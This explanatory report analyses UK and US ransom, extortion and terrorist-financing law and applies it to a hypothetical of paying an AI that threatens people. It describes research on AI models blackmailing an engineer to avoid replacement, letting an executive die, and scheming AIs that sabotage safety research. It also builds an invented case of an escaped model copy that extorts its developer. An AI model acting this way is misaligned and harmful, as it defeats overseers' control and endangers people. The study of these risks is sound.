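# Ransom and extortion payments in law, and what they imply for paying a threatening AI

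## Why compare paying a threatening AI with paying a ransom?

A ransom is money or anything else of value that someone gives so that another party releases a person, a thing or data they wrongfully hold, or refrains from a harm they have threatened. Kidnappers, pirates and criminal hackers demand ransoms. Victims often want to pay to end the matter, while governments worry about where the money goes and whom it will encourage. The United Kingdom and the United States have no single law of ransom. Instead, they have offences of financing terrorism, sanctions that forbid payments to named people and groups, limits on who may pay ransomware gangs (criminals who lock or steal data with malicious software and then demand money), and rules for the insurance that reimburses a ransom.

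Legislators wrote these rules with human payees in mind. In June 2025, AI safety researchers published detailed proposals for paying AI systems in return for cooperation. The same month Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several developers would blackmail people in a simulated company. These developments raise the question of whether anyone could lawfully pay an AI system that had gained power over people and wanted something in return for not using it. No court has decided this. Any answer has to argue by analogy from the law on human extortionists, so its strength depends on how similar the two cases are.

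### Ransom, extortion, settlement and reward

Extortion means obtaining value by a wrongful threat. An extortionist makes a demand backed by leverage, which is the power to make things worse for someone who refuses. The nearest offence in English law is blackmail, and its legal test matters most when distinguishing a ransom from a settlement. The payee commits the extortion, and the ransom is what the payer hands over in response. The payer need not be the person in danger. For example, a family pays for a hostage, and a hospital might pay to protect its patients.

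A settlement is an agreement in which each side gives something up to end a dispute or claim. Suppose a supplier threatens to sue over an unpaid £50,000 invoice and then accepts £35,000. The supplier gives up the rest of the claim, and the customer gives up the chance of winning at trial. The customer pays because of the threat, but nobody would call this extortion, so a threat alone can't be what makes a payment extortion.

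A reward is payment for help or information, and refusing to pay it leaves the payer no worse off than if the payee had never turned up. Someone who finds a lost dog, brings it home and collects the £100 on the poster has earned a reward. If the finder instead keeps the dog in a shed until the owner pays £100, the payment is a ransom, because the owner won't get the dog back without paying.

That test is harder to apply when the payee caused the problem. A hacker who breaks into a company's network uninvited and then offers to explain the hole for a fee has made no explicit threat. Whether the company is "no worse off" for refusing depends on whether the baseline is its position before the break-in or after it. Several of the proposals for paying AI systems raise the same difficulty.

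### Four legal questions

Arguments about ransoms tend to run together four questions that have separate answers.

- Is the demand a crime? This question is about the payee's conduct.
- Is paying a crime? This one is about the payer, and about anyone who helps, such as a bank or a negotiator.
- Can either side enforce the agreement? A payee might sue for an unpaid second instalment. A payer might ask for the money back on the ground of duress, meaning illegitimate pressure that lets a party undo a contract.
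- Can the payer insure the loss? Here the dispute is between the payer and an insurer, and the payee is not involved at all.

Paying a kidnapper is not a crime merely because kidnapping is, though assuming so is the most common mistake. A shopkeeper who pays protection money is a victim of extortion, and a state that wants to punish the shopkeeper for paying needs a separate rule with its own justification. A payment can also be illegal when nobody has made a threat. For example, a company that buys timber at a fair price from someone on a sanctions list may commit an offence. And a court may refuse to enforce a promise that someone made at gunpoint, even if keeping it would be legal.

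AI systems are not legal persons, so a prosecutor cannot charge one with blackmail, and it cannot sue for an unpaid balance. The payer is still a company or a human being with a duty to obey the law, so rules aimed at payers can apply in full even when rules aimed at payees have no one to apply to. This is the main reason for looking to ransom law, where the payee is often out of reach and the state regulates the payer instead.

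### Proposals to pay AI systems

An AI deal is a promise to give an AI system money, computing power or another benefit in return for its cooperation. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris set out the best-developed version of this idea in *Making deals with early schemers*, published by Redwood Research on 20 June 2025. They use "schemer" to mean an AI that secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend and behaves well only while that suits it.

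Their example is a fictional company in March 2028 whose model, CoCo-Q, is a schemer too weak to seize power. It does most of its work honestly but quietly sabotages safety research when it can. The company never finds out, and in December it deploys a stronger model, which takes over. They think a bargain with CoCo-Q could have prevented this, because CoCo-Q had little to hope for otherwise. They call an AI "early" only if it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI should also expect a successor with different goals to replace it.

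Redwood Research lists what the company would buy from the AI: demonstrations of the AI's own misalignment, reports of security holes, the signals that copies of a model use to collude, and useful research ideas. It also lists an end to sabotage and a promise not to try to take over the company.

The payment would be a donation to a foundation, earmarked for that AI's interests. Once the company had partly verified the AI's cooperation, the AI could spend some of the money on anything harmless. Most of it would stay invested in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its word.

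The proposal includes a foundation because an AI has no legal personality and so cannot make the company pay. A board of trustees would represent the AI's interests, and the AI would then have to trust the trustees more than the developer. Redwood Research concedes that binding trustees to such a purpose might be "pretty hard", because the legal system wasn't designed for it, and recommends choosing them carefully.

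A week later, Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, offered a way to do without the foundation, crediting the core idea to a discussion with Professor Gabriel Weil. The developer signs ordinary contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the developer, so that both parties give something under the contract. The developer agrees to pay each person if the AI proves to have been safe and useful and would spend the money acceptably. Separately, each person promises the AI to spend whatever they receive as it asks, including any money they win by suing the developer. The AI relies on the courts to enforce the developer's contract with each person, but no court would enforce the person's promise to the AI, so for that it relies on the person's character.

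One reader suggested using an escrow agent to remove the temptation to keep the money. Another, Katalina Hernandez, a UK and EU lawyer who works on AI governance, asked what would stop the developer from bankrupting the intermediary or quietly settling with them. Nardo came to think that the credibility would come mostly from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and that the legal mechanism would add little.

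The intermediary also matters for ransom law. Under both schemes the money goes first to a person or an organization run by people, so a regulator would have a name to check against a sanctions list.

Alexa Pan, who studies such bargains at Redwood Research, published a taxonomy of the barriers to them in April 2026. Either side may have too little to gain, the AI may not trust the humans, or the humans may not trust the AI. Suppose an AI would accept $90 for its help and a company would pay up to $100. With perfect trust, they can agree on any price in between. If each sees only a 50% chance that the other will keep its side of the deal, the AI needs an offer of at least $180 to make up for the times it gets nothing, and the company will offer at most $50, so they can't agree. If the AI had been willing to accept $10 with perfect trust, it would now need $20, and a deal would still be possible.

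The AI has reason to distrust its developer, which can plant false beliefs in it through training, stage a fake offer to see whether it confesses, or take back money that the AI has no legal right to own. The humans can test evidence of past sabotage soon after they receive it, but they can't verify a promise not to attempt a takeover, just as a company that pays a hacker to delete stolen files can't confirm that no copy survives. The people negotiating may also lack the authority to give the AI what it wants, particularly if it wants something from a government.

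It is uncertain whether current models respond to payment at all. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. This gives little support to the idea that payment itself changes behaviour, at least with that model.

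None of these authors proposes paying ransoms. They imagine humans making an offer to an AI that has threatened nobody. Even so, their shopping list straddles the line. Research ideas are ordinary paid work, and a report of someone else's security hole would earn a reward. Paying an AI to stop sabotaging its developer is harder to place, because the company is buying relief from a harm that the AI itself inflicts. If the AI raises the subject first, and makes clear that the sabotage will go on until it gets paid, the same transfer meets the definition of a ransom. Redwood Research expects that either side might open negotiations. (Critics add that a practice of paying could invite threats, which is a question about deterrence.)

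### Why an AI system might make a threat

A threat needs a goal, an obstacle that a person controls, and leverage over that person. Anthropic's researchers built a test that included all three. They were looking for behaviour they called "agentic misalignment". An agent here is an AI that acts through tools such as email instead of only answering questions. Nolan (2025) reported the results for *Fortune* in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*.

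In the best-known scenario, first tested on Claude Opus 4, the researchers placed the model inside a fictional company and gave it access to the internal email. It could learn from the emails that the company was about to replace it, and that the engineer behind the decision was having an extramarital affair. The researchers encouraged it to consider the long-term consequences of its responses, and designed the scenario so that its only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. In most runs it threatened to expose the affair in order to stay in operation. That benefit has no obvious price in pounds, but "other value" in the definition of a ransom is broad enough to cover it.

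The study covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Nolan reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, the models could let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most took actions that led to the death.

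These percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The researchers said that they had forced a choice between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer other options. They called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". But the study did show that these models, given a motive and a secret, could use the secret as leverage without being instructed to make a threat.

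According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the same test, with no blackmail. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces the original behaviour to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat and did little to show a model how to behave when it could act through tools. The model seems to have treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it in the way such stories about AI usually go. It misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude.

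Their attempts to reduce this misconduct show why a perfect score should be interpreted carefully. Training a version of Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well cut its average misconduct rate across three tests, including one for blackmail, only from 22% to 15%. Adding the AI's ethical reasoning to the examples cut the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own moral dilemmas, worked equally well. Kutasov and colleagues prefer this last method because training on scenarios like those in the test can hide a fault without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

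There is little evidence from outside Anthropic. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes a small replication of the blackmail scenario, with an executive as the target, on models from several vendors. Under standard prompting, the models refused. Under the experimental prompting method the study was designed to test, they gave hedged answers, largely because they ran out of space before reaching a decision. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. That seems right, because the original test has been famous since 2025 and a newer model may well have seen descriptions of it in training. Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing cannot yet rule out a Claude model choosing catastrophic action on its own.

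So the 96% figure no longer describes current Claude models, and the zero that replaced it comes from the developer's own run of a well-known test. Neither number establishes how a model would behave with real leverage over real people. The legal question matters as long as such a threat is possible, since a company that received one would have to decide quickly whether it was allowed to pay.

### The running case

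This report tests each body of law on three versions of an invented case. A developer discovers a copy of its AI model running on servers outside the company. The copy contacts the developer and asks for something.

- In variant 1, the copy offers to reveal which of the developer's safety tests it sabotaged, if the developer gives £2 million to a charity that the copy names.
- In variant 2, the copy has stolen customer records. It will publish them unless £2 million in cryptocurrency reaches a particular wallet.
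- In variant 3, the copy will disable hospital booking systems unless it receives payment and the government withdraws a law on AI.

The first two sums are identical, so any difference in their legal treatment must come from something other than the amount. The recipients differ. A charity usually has trustees and a public address, whereas a cryptocurrency wallet may belong to anyone, including a human criminal using the model as a front. The people at risk differ too. The customers in variant 2 and the patients in variant 3 take no part in the negotiation, and in variant 1 the copy has threatened nobody, although it is offering to sell knowledge of damage it caused. Variant 3 also includes a demand that the developer cannot meet, because a company cannot repeal a law.

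## Is it a crime to pay a kidnapper, pirate or blackmailer?

In England and the United States, it is a crime to demand a ransom but normally not to pay one. Both countries treat the payer as a victim. Separate rules cover payments to terrorists and people under sanctions. Otherwise, a family that pays a kidnapper or a company that pays a blackmailer breaks no law merely by paying.

The statutory definitions of these crimes help to explain this. In English law, blackmail is complete once the blackmailer makes the demand, before the victim pays. Kidnapping continues until the hostage is free, but a family that pays is trying to end it. In the US, the main federal extortion statute, the Hobbs Act, defines extortion as obtaining property from someone with their consent, when force or fear induced that consent, so the victim's agreement to pay is part of the crime against them. Another federal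 statute makes it a crime to knowingly receive, possess or dispose of ransom money from a kidnapping, and does not mention the person who delivers it.

English lawyers give the same answer about paying hackers. The law firm Simmons & Simmons told insurers in *The legality of cyber extortion payments* (2018) that paying a ransom "is not of itself illegal", and that most cyber policies cover such payments. This rule comes from the absence of a ban and judges' refusal to create one, not from a statute. Parliament did, however, once ban a particular kind of ransom.

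### The Ransom Act 1782

In the eighteenth century, owners or captains of ships captured by an enemy often bought them back. They promised to pay later and sometimes gave hostages as security. Parliament banned this with an Act entitled *Prohibiting the Ransoming of Ships*, now usually called the Ransom Act 1782. According to its preamble, ransoming led to "great Abuses" and on the whole did the King's subjects more harm than good.

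From 1 June 1782, an Act barred British subjects from ransoming a British ship or its cargo from wartime captors. The Act voided any contract or security for such a ransom and imposed a £500 penalty on the payer for each offence, which anyone who sued could collect. Captains who might not yet have heard of the Act had a grace period of two months for ships sailing from foreign European ports and four months for ships sailing from further away.

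Modern judges have described this as a rule about ships taken by the King's enemies. The text is a little wider, because it also covers captures by "any Persons committing Hostilities" against British subjects, which might have included some pirates. It was never a general ban on ransoms, since it did not apply to ransoms for a merchant kidnapped on land or a stolen painting.

Parliament later repealed the 1782 Act. In 1981, it also repealed the section of the *Naval Prize Act 1864* that gave the government a separate power to regulate ransom by order. That section still appears in the version published by New Zealand Legislation.

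Judges have drawn two arguments from this history. The first is that Parliament would not have needed an Act to forbid ransom payments if they had already been unlawful. The second is that, since Parliament removed the ban, judges should be slow to restore it. The first seems to me better. Parliament was clearing away old naval legislation, and nobody there was thinking about Somali pirates at the time, so the repeal doesn't show that it approved of paying them.

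### Masefield v Amlin

The leading modern case began on 19 August 2008, when Somali pirates seized the tanker *Bunga Melati Dua* in the Gulf of Aden on her way from Malaysia to Rotterdam. One crew member died in the capture. The ship was carrying two parcels of biodiesel owned by a company called Masefield. The ship's owner, the Malaysian shipping company MISC, soon began negotiating with the pirates. On 18 September, while the talks continued, Masefield claimed on its insurance for the total loss of the cargo. MISC paid the ransom about ten days later, and the ship reached Rotterdam on 26 October.

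By then the biodiesel had lost much of its value. The High Court judgment, reported together with the Court of Appeal's *Masefield AG v Amlin Corporate Member Ltd* (2011), puts Masefield's claim against its insurer, Amlin, at about $7 million. The ransom was $2 million, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Public policy and the payment of ransoms* (2011). Law Gazette's *Shipping* values the ship and cargo at $80 million, so MISC had paid about 2.5% of their value to get them back.

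Masefield, the cargo owner, objected to ransoms to support its insurance claim, even though it had got its cargo back because somebody else paid one. To prove an actual total loss, it had to show that on 18 September it had been "irretrievably deprived" of the biodiesel. Everyone knew that MISC would probably ransom the ship, so Masefield could meet that test only if the court ignored the prospect of a ransom. It accepted that paying was legal but argued that giving in to extortion was contrary to public policy.

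Masefield lost in both courts. On the insurance point, the Court of Appeal held that a cargo is not irretrievably lost when a relatively small payment will very likely recover it. Lord Justice Rix, who gave the judgment, then turned to public policy, the doctrine under which judges refuse to recognise an arrangement that harms the public even if no statute forbids it.

He began by noting that no legislation banned ransoms, so paying one was not illegal. He then applied the test from an older House of Lords case, *Fender v St John-Mildmay*, under which judges should invoke public policy only where the harm to the public is "substantially incontestable". Paying pirates plainly does some harm, because it rewards them and funds further attacks. But refusing to pay leaves the crew in captivity, and the trial judge had found that ransom was the only realistic way to free a ship. Somalia had no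 effective government to negotiate with, and a military rescue would have put the hostages at risk. In the year to November 2008, pirates had released some 30 ships for more than $60 million in total.

The trial judge also found that paying an agreed ransom had invariably led to the ship's release, which helps explain why the courts could treat a ransom as a sensible commercial expense. The Somali pirates had a reputation to protect. An extortionist with no track record would give the payer much less assurance.

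Rix LJ also considered what politicians had said. ICLR's *Piracy in the Gulf between law and morality* recounts that a House of Lords committee, reporting on Somali piracy in April 2010, wanted paying pirates to remain legal and recommended that shipowners use experienced negotiators. Rix LJ described an "unexpressed complicity" between the pirates, the shipping industry and governments, in which the pirates kept their demands at a level the industry could bear and governments stood aloof without condemning the payments. A judge could hardly find a clear public policy in that. He also called payment "the act not of the aggressor but of the victim", in a passage quoted in 7KBW's case note on the appeal.

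The court also reasoned that ransoms could not be against public policy because marine insurance already let a shipowner recover them as a "sue and labour" expense, meaning a reasonable cost of saving the insured property from a danger the policy covers. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the main authority for recovering ransoms was *Royal Boskalis*, where the insurers' barrister had not argued that they were contrary to public policy. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because an insured can recover a ransom only if paying it was legal.

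The judgment doesn't oblige anyone to pay. Rix LJ compared paying a ransom to spending an extravagant sum to save a ship from the rocks, which an owner might quite sensibly decide not to do. HFW's *Piracy Update* (2011) notes that the court did not regard a payment made under threat to life or liberty as a bribe on its face, but did not consider the Bribery Act 2010, which was not yet in force. HFW, a law firm that handles hijackings, thought that ransoms paid in the way it had seen would not breach that Act.

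*Masefield* was a civil dispute about insurance. That does not weaken the general answer much, because a criminal court could convict the payer only of an existing offence, and the Court of Appeal found no legislation creating one. Rix LJ limited his conclusion to "as matters stand at present", and Parliament could change the law with a short Act.

### Paying by giving up a claim

A ransom does not have to be cash. *Royal Boskalis Westminster N.V. and others v. Trevor Rex Mountain and others* (Court of Appeal, 1997) concerned a group of Dutch companies that were dredging the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq responded to United Nations sanctions with a law seizing the assets of companies from countries that enforced them. It then set terms for releasing the dredging fleet and the workers.

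The companies had to abandon claims they valued at about 84 million guilders and send 24.25 million guilders to bank accounts in Switzerland and Austria. The Iraqis threatened to use 123 European employees as human shields. The project manager signed on 6 December 1990, and the fleet and staff got out. Iraqi secret service officers told him they would kill him if he disclosed the agreement.

The companies then asked their insurers to reimburse the value of the abandoned claims as a sue and labour expense. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith accepted that insurers must in principle cover a ransom unless paying it is illegal, and that giving up a valuable right could count as an expense. For example, a shipowner who cancels a £10,000 loan to a salvage company in return for a rescue has incurred an expense of £10,000.

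Even so, he held that the insurers owed nothing. The companies had given up their claims under the most extreme duress, and he thought "any civilised tribunal" would refuse to enforce such a surrender. The companies could still pursue the claims in arbitration in Paris as if they had never signed, so they had not shown a loss.

The trial judge, Rix, who later decided *Masefield*, had disagreed. He reasoned that a victim who has paid a ransom has suffered a loss even if the law offers a way of getting it back. Stuart-Smith LJ answered that this assumes the victim has parted with something, and a victim who has only made an unenforceable promise has not. A victim who has already handed over cash is worse off in practice, because someone has to recover it from the extortionist.

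A victim may therefore be free to promise a ransom and equally free to break the promise once the hostages are safe. This gives an extortionist a good reason to insist on cash in advance. (The transfer of the 24.25 million guilders also broke Dutch and Swiss sanctions law, which raised separate problems.)

### Sharing the cost of a negotiation

By 2017 the legality of paying pirates was so settled that nobody disputed it in a Supreme Court case about who should bear the cost of a ransom. The case concerned the chemical tanker *Longchamp*, which seven armed pirates boarded in the Gulf of Aden on 29 January 2009. The next day their negotiator demanded $6 million. The owners aimed to pay $1.5 million and first offered $373,000. After 51 days the two sides agreed on $1.85 million, and the owners arranged for the money to be dropped into the sea near the ship.

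The dispute concerned general average, an ancient rule of maritime law. When someone reasonably makes a sacrifice or spends money to save a voyage from danger, everyone whose property was at risk shares the cost in proportion. The cargo owners accepted that they had to contribute to the ransom and to the fees of the professional negotiators. They objected to sharing the cost of running the ship during the talks, which came to about $160,000:

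| Expense during the 51 days | Amount (US$) |
|---|---|
| Crew wages | 75,724.80 |
| Bonus for working in a high-risk area | 70,058.70 |
| Food and supplies for the crew | 3,315.00 |
| Fuel | 11,115.45 |

The contract incorporated international rules on general average. Rule F allows an extra expense, up to the amount saved, if the owner incurred it in place of another expense that the parties would have shared. The owners argued that they had spent $160,000 on waiting instead of a further $4.15 million on ransom.

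The lower courts thought that this argument worked only if paying the full $6 million would have been reasonable. They held that it would have been, even though the ship and cargo together were worth only about $4.7 million. In the UK Supreme Court's *Mitsui & Co Ltd and others v Beteiligungsgesellschaft LPG Tankerflotte* (2017), Lord Neuberger doubted that paying the full amount would have been reasonable, since the evidence suggested that no shipowner had ever accepted a Somali pirate's first demand. On the other hand, a wounded sailor was on board and the cargo was perishable.

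He found he didn't need to decide this. In his view, the test under Rule F is whether the parties would have shared the kind of expense that was avoided, and a ransom is that kind of expense. On the lower courts' reading, an owner who resisted an outrageous demand would, strangely, have recovered less than one who resisted a modest one.

The owners won by four judges to one. Lord Mance dissented because he thought Rule F was meant for owners who take some unusual step, and that any owner would be expected to haggle with pirates. The cargo's share of general average was 14.44%, so only about $23,000 was at stake in the Supreme Court. But the decision gives shipowners a reason to hold out for a lower ransom, since the others with property at risk must now help to pay for the delay. Courts have continued to treat such disputes as ordinary commercial ones. In *Herculito Maritime Ltd and Others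 v Gunvor International Bv and Others 'Polar'* (2021), another case about sharing a pirate ransom, the cargo owners' defence depended on how the Court of Appeal read the contract of carriage.

### Does the payer launder money?

A payer knows that the money is going to a criminal, so the payment can look like money laundering. The UK's three main money laundering offences are in sections 327 to 329 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. They cover hiding or transferring criminal property, joining an arrangement that helps someone else keep or control it, and acquiring, using or possessing it. Property is criminal, roughly, if it is a benefit from crime and the defendant knows or suspects that it is.

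A ransom usually starts as somebody's savings or a company's ordinary funds, so it matters when the money becomes criminal property. In *Regina v L, G etc*, decided in 2005, the Court of Appeal gave its opinion that the property must already be criminal when it is transferred.

The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *R v GH* in 2015. Fraud victims had paid money into H's bank accounts, which he had let the fraudster use. The court held that the three offences apply only to property that an earlier, separate crime has made criminal. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains that the offences are not aimed at people who use clean money to commit a crime. According to Peters & Peters' *When is an arrangement criminal for the purposes of section 328 POCA?* (2015), the victims' money was lawful when they paid it and became criminal in the fraudster's hands. H could still have committed an offence, because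 he kept the money in his accounts for the fraudster after that.

None of these cases involved a ransom, but their reasoning extends easily to one. A payer who hands over clean money is in the same position as the fraud victims, since the money becomes criminal only when the extortionist has it. Someone who looks after it for the extortionist is in H's position. In variant 2 of the running case, where the copy demands £2 million not to publish customer records, the developer would be safe under this distinction. A person who knowingly held the cryptocurrency for the copy would be at more risk, though a prosecutor would first have to show that someone had committed a crime, and an AI acting alone may not be capable of committing one.

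This makes some earlier advice look too cautious. UK Parliament's *Committee publish report on money laundering and terrorism* (2009) reports that a House of Lords committee did not want to criminalise ransoms but said that shipowners must seek the authorities' consent before paying. The committee worried that pirates might be funding terrorism, and called the government complacent for not looking into this. The possible link to terrorism is a good reason to tell the authorities about a ransom, but after *R v GH* it is hard to see why a payer with clean money would need their consent under these three sections.

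American law is wider in one respect, because a federal money-laundering offence covers even clean money if someone sends it across the US border intending to promote certain crimes. A ransom payer would usually not commit this offence, since a father who wires money to free his daughter doesn't intend to promote kidnapping.

### Countries that legislated against paying

Italy's Law 82 of 1991, passed after two decades of kidnappings for ransom, makes payment difficult. The authorities freeze the assets of the kidnapped person and close relatives. The law also voids ransom insurance and punishes people who help to get round the freeze. Prosecutors can authorise a controlled payment as part of an investigation. Because the assets are frozen before a ransom is paid, the state doesn't have to prosecute relatives afterwards, but the freeze gives families a strong reason not to call the police.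 Researchers disagree about how far the law reduced kidnapping.

In April 2022, Nigeria's Senate passed an amendment to the country's terrorism legislation that would have set a prison sentence of at least 15 years for anyone who paid a kidnapper. The amendment also needed the approval of the House of Representatives and the president's signature, and it is doubtful whether it ever came into force. President Buhari signed a new terrorism Act the following month, but that Act began as a different bill. Some news reports have since described the ban as law and others as a proposal that stalled. Without clear evidence that it was enacted, the amendment is not a reliable example of a working ban.

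Colombia restricted ransom payments in 1993, but its Constitutional Court cut the restrictions back within the year. Law 40 of 1993, a response to one of the worst kidnapping problems in the world, punished people who arranged ransom insurance or acted as intermediaries in a ransom negotiation, among other things. In judgment C-542 of 1993, the court held that the state could not punish people for paying to save a hostage's life or freedom. The state could still punish those who got involved for their own gain.

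One of the court's arguments was necessity. Criminal law commonly excuses someone who does a lesser harm because it is the only way to prevent a greater one. Paying a kidnapper does harm, since the money may fund more kidnappings, but the alternative may be the hostage's death, and the family did nothing to create the choice. The court also relied on the right to life, which the Colombian constitution describes as inviolable, and on a constitutional duty to help people whose lives are in danger. A state that has failed to protect someone from kidnappers has weak grounds for forbidding the family to try to rescue them.

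One objection is that future victims also have a right to life, and a ban that stopped kidnappings could save more people than it condemned. The court put the hostage who is in danger now ahead of people whom a ban might protect later. That priority is easier to defend when the effect of a ban is uncertain, as it was in Colombia, than it would be if there were good evidence that bans work.

The necessity argument also depends on what the extortionist is threatening. It is strongest for a hostage and weak for a shipowner who wants a cargo back. English criminal law makes a similar distinction, since duress is a defence only for someone who acts because of a threat of death or serious injury. If Parliament banned ransoms, the developer in variant 3 could at least argue that patients might die if the hospital booking systems went down. In variant 2, the developer would have to show that publishing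 the records would put somebody in physical danger.

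## When does paying a ransom become terrorist financing?

In the UK, a ransom payer commits a crime if they know, or have reasonable cause to suspect, that the money will or may fund terrorism. The offence applies to a hostage's mother as well as to a shipping company, and there is no exception for people who pay to save a life. In the US, it is a crime to knowingly give money to a foreign group that the government has designated as terrorist. So the rule that victims may pay has an exception, which depends on who the kidnappers are and what they might do with the money.

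### What counts as terrorism

Section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000) defines terrorism as the use or threat of action that meets three conditions.

- The action involves serious violence against a person or serious damage to property, endangers someone else's life, creates a serious risk to public health or safety, or aims to seriously disrupt an electronic system.
- Its aim is to influence a government or an international governmental organisation, or to intimidate the public or a section of the public.
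- Its purpose is to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

The government and the public in this definition can be those of any country. In *R v F* (2007), the Court of Appeal refused to make an exception for people fighting a tyrannical regime. In *What would a good definition of ‘terrorism’ look like?*, written for the campaign group Liberty, Tecca (2026) criticises this "one-size-fits-all" definition, on which hundreds of powers and offences depend.

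Most kidnappings for money fall outside the definition. A gang that abducts a merchant and asks his family for $100,000 meets the first condition but neither of the others. The Somali pirates in *Masefield* came closer, because the second condition does not apply when the action involves firearms or explosives. But no one could show that they had a cause to advance, so the court could treat them as ordinary criminals.

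If the pirates want only money but hand a share of each ransom to an armed Islamist group on shore, part of the ransom may pay for bombings. The payer's liability depends on that possible use, so a ransom can be terrorist financing even when the kidnappers' motive is purely commercial.

The UK government keeps a list of banned, or "proscribed", organisations. Under section 1(5), anything done for the benefit of one of them counts as done for the purposes of terrorism, so showing that the group spent the ransom on food would not help a payer. But none of the funding offences requires the payee to be on the list. If the group is unlisted, the prosecutor has to show that the money might have gone towards acts that meet the three conditions.

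In variant 3 of the running case, a copy of an AI model threatens hospital systems unless the government withdraws a law. This fits the first two conditions well, but it is much less clear that an AI can act for a cause.

### The funding offences

Sections 15 to 18 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* cover almost everyone who might handle a ransom.

| Section | Conduct | Who might commit it |
|---|---|---|
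| 15(1) | Inviting someone to provide money or other property | A brother who launches an appeal for the ransom |
| 15(2) | Receiving it | A friend who collects the donations |
| 15(3) | Providing it | The payer |
| 16 | Using it for terrorism, or possessing it | A courier who carries the cash |
| 17 | Taking part in an arrangement that makes it available to someone else | A negotiator or a bank |
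| 18 | Taking part in an arrangement that helps someone keep or control terrorist property | Someone who hides the ransom for the group |

To convict a payer under section 15(3) or a negotiator under section 17, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew or had "reasonable cause to suspect" that the money would or might go to terrorism. For the offences of inviting, receiving and possessing money, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant either intended the money to be used for terrorism or had reasonable cause to suspect that it might be. Section 18 reverses the burden of proof, so the defendant must show that they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that the arrangement concerned terrorist property.

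Using clean money protects ransom payers from money laundering charges, but not from a charge under section 15(3), which concerns where the money goes, regardless of its source. Getting a hostage back is no defence either, because the offence covers providing money "whether or not for consideration", meaning whether or not the payer receives anything in return.

The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, with or without a fine. Section 17A, added in 2015, applies the same maximum to insurers who reimburse a terrorist ransom. According to Part 6 of the explanatory notes to the 2015 Act, all these offences can cover payments made outside the UK, so a family in Leeds can't avoid them by asking a cousin in Dubai to make the transfer.

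### "Reasonable cause to suspect"

The leading case on this phrase is *R v Sally Lane and John Letts* (2018). Lane and Letts, a couple from Oxford, had a son who had travelled to territory in Syria held by Islamic State (ISIS). Prosecutors charged them under section 17 over money they had sent, or arranged to send, overseas. Before the trial, the judge had to decide what the prosecution needed to prove about the parents' state of mind, and the dispute reached the UK Supreme Court.

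The parents argued that nobody could have "reasonable cause to suspect" something without actually suspecting it. They relied on a long-standing presumption that Parliament does not intend to make criminals of blameless people. The prosecution replied that the test was objective, so it was enough that the facts known to the parents would have made a reasonable person suspicious, whatever the parents thought.

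All five judges agreed with the prosecution. Lord Hughes, who gave the judgment, said that the presumption helps when a statute is silent or ambiguous about the defendant's state of mind, but that this statute was clear. The 1976 and 1984 versions of the offence had applied to a person "knowing or suspecting" that money might go to terrorism. In 1989, Parliament replaced this with "knowing or having reasonable cause to suspect", and he could see no reason for the change except to remove the need to prove actual suspicion. Section 19 of the current Act uses the phrase "believes or suspects", which suggests that the drafters chose different words when they wanted to require actual suspicion.

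The parents' best authority was *R v Saik*, in which the House of Lords had read a similar phrase in a money laundering offence as requiring actual suspicion. Lord Hughes explained that the money laundering offence, unlike section 17, also required the defendant to act with the purpose of helping someone avoid prosecution or confiscation. Nobody can have that purpose without suspecting that the property came from crime.

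He denied that this made the offence one of strict liability, in which the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. A court must ask whether a reasonable person with the information the defendant had "would (not might or could)" suspect that the money might be used for terrorism.

This protects payers less than it seems to, because the test is met if a reasonable person would suspect only that the money *might* go to terrorism. In an earlier money laundering case, *R v Da Silva*, the Court of Appeal held that suspecting something means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true. If a family's daughter disappears in a region where both bandits and jihadists take hostages, and an anonymous caller asks for cash, the family may sincerely believe that they are dealing with bandits. But a reasonable person would probably suspect that the money might reach the jihadists.

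The test also puts well-informed payers in a worse position. A family that researches local armed groups, or hires a negotiator who knows them, acquires the sort of information that gives it reasonable cause to suspect. Asking no questions may reduce the family's legal risk, but not if the danger was obvious from what it already knew.

In 2019 a jury convicted the parents over a transfer of £223, and the judge gave each a suspended sentence of 15 months. They hadn't paid a ransom, and nobody claimed that they supported ISIS. The case matters to ransom payers because it shows that neither love for a child nor sincere optimism about where the money would go takes a payer outside the offence. Such factors can reduce the sentence, as Lord Hughes expected them to when a defendant had no actual suspicion.

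### Asking the authorities first

A payer who suspects a link to terrorism can ask for permission to pay. Under section 21(1) of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, a person acting with the express consent of a police officer does not commit an offence under sections 15 to 18. Section 21ZA provides a more formal route through the National Crime Agency (NCA). Before becoming involved in the payment, the payer tells an authorised NCA officer that they suspect the money is terrorist property, and why. If the officer consents, the payment is not an offence under those sections.

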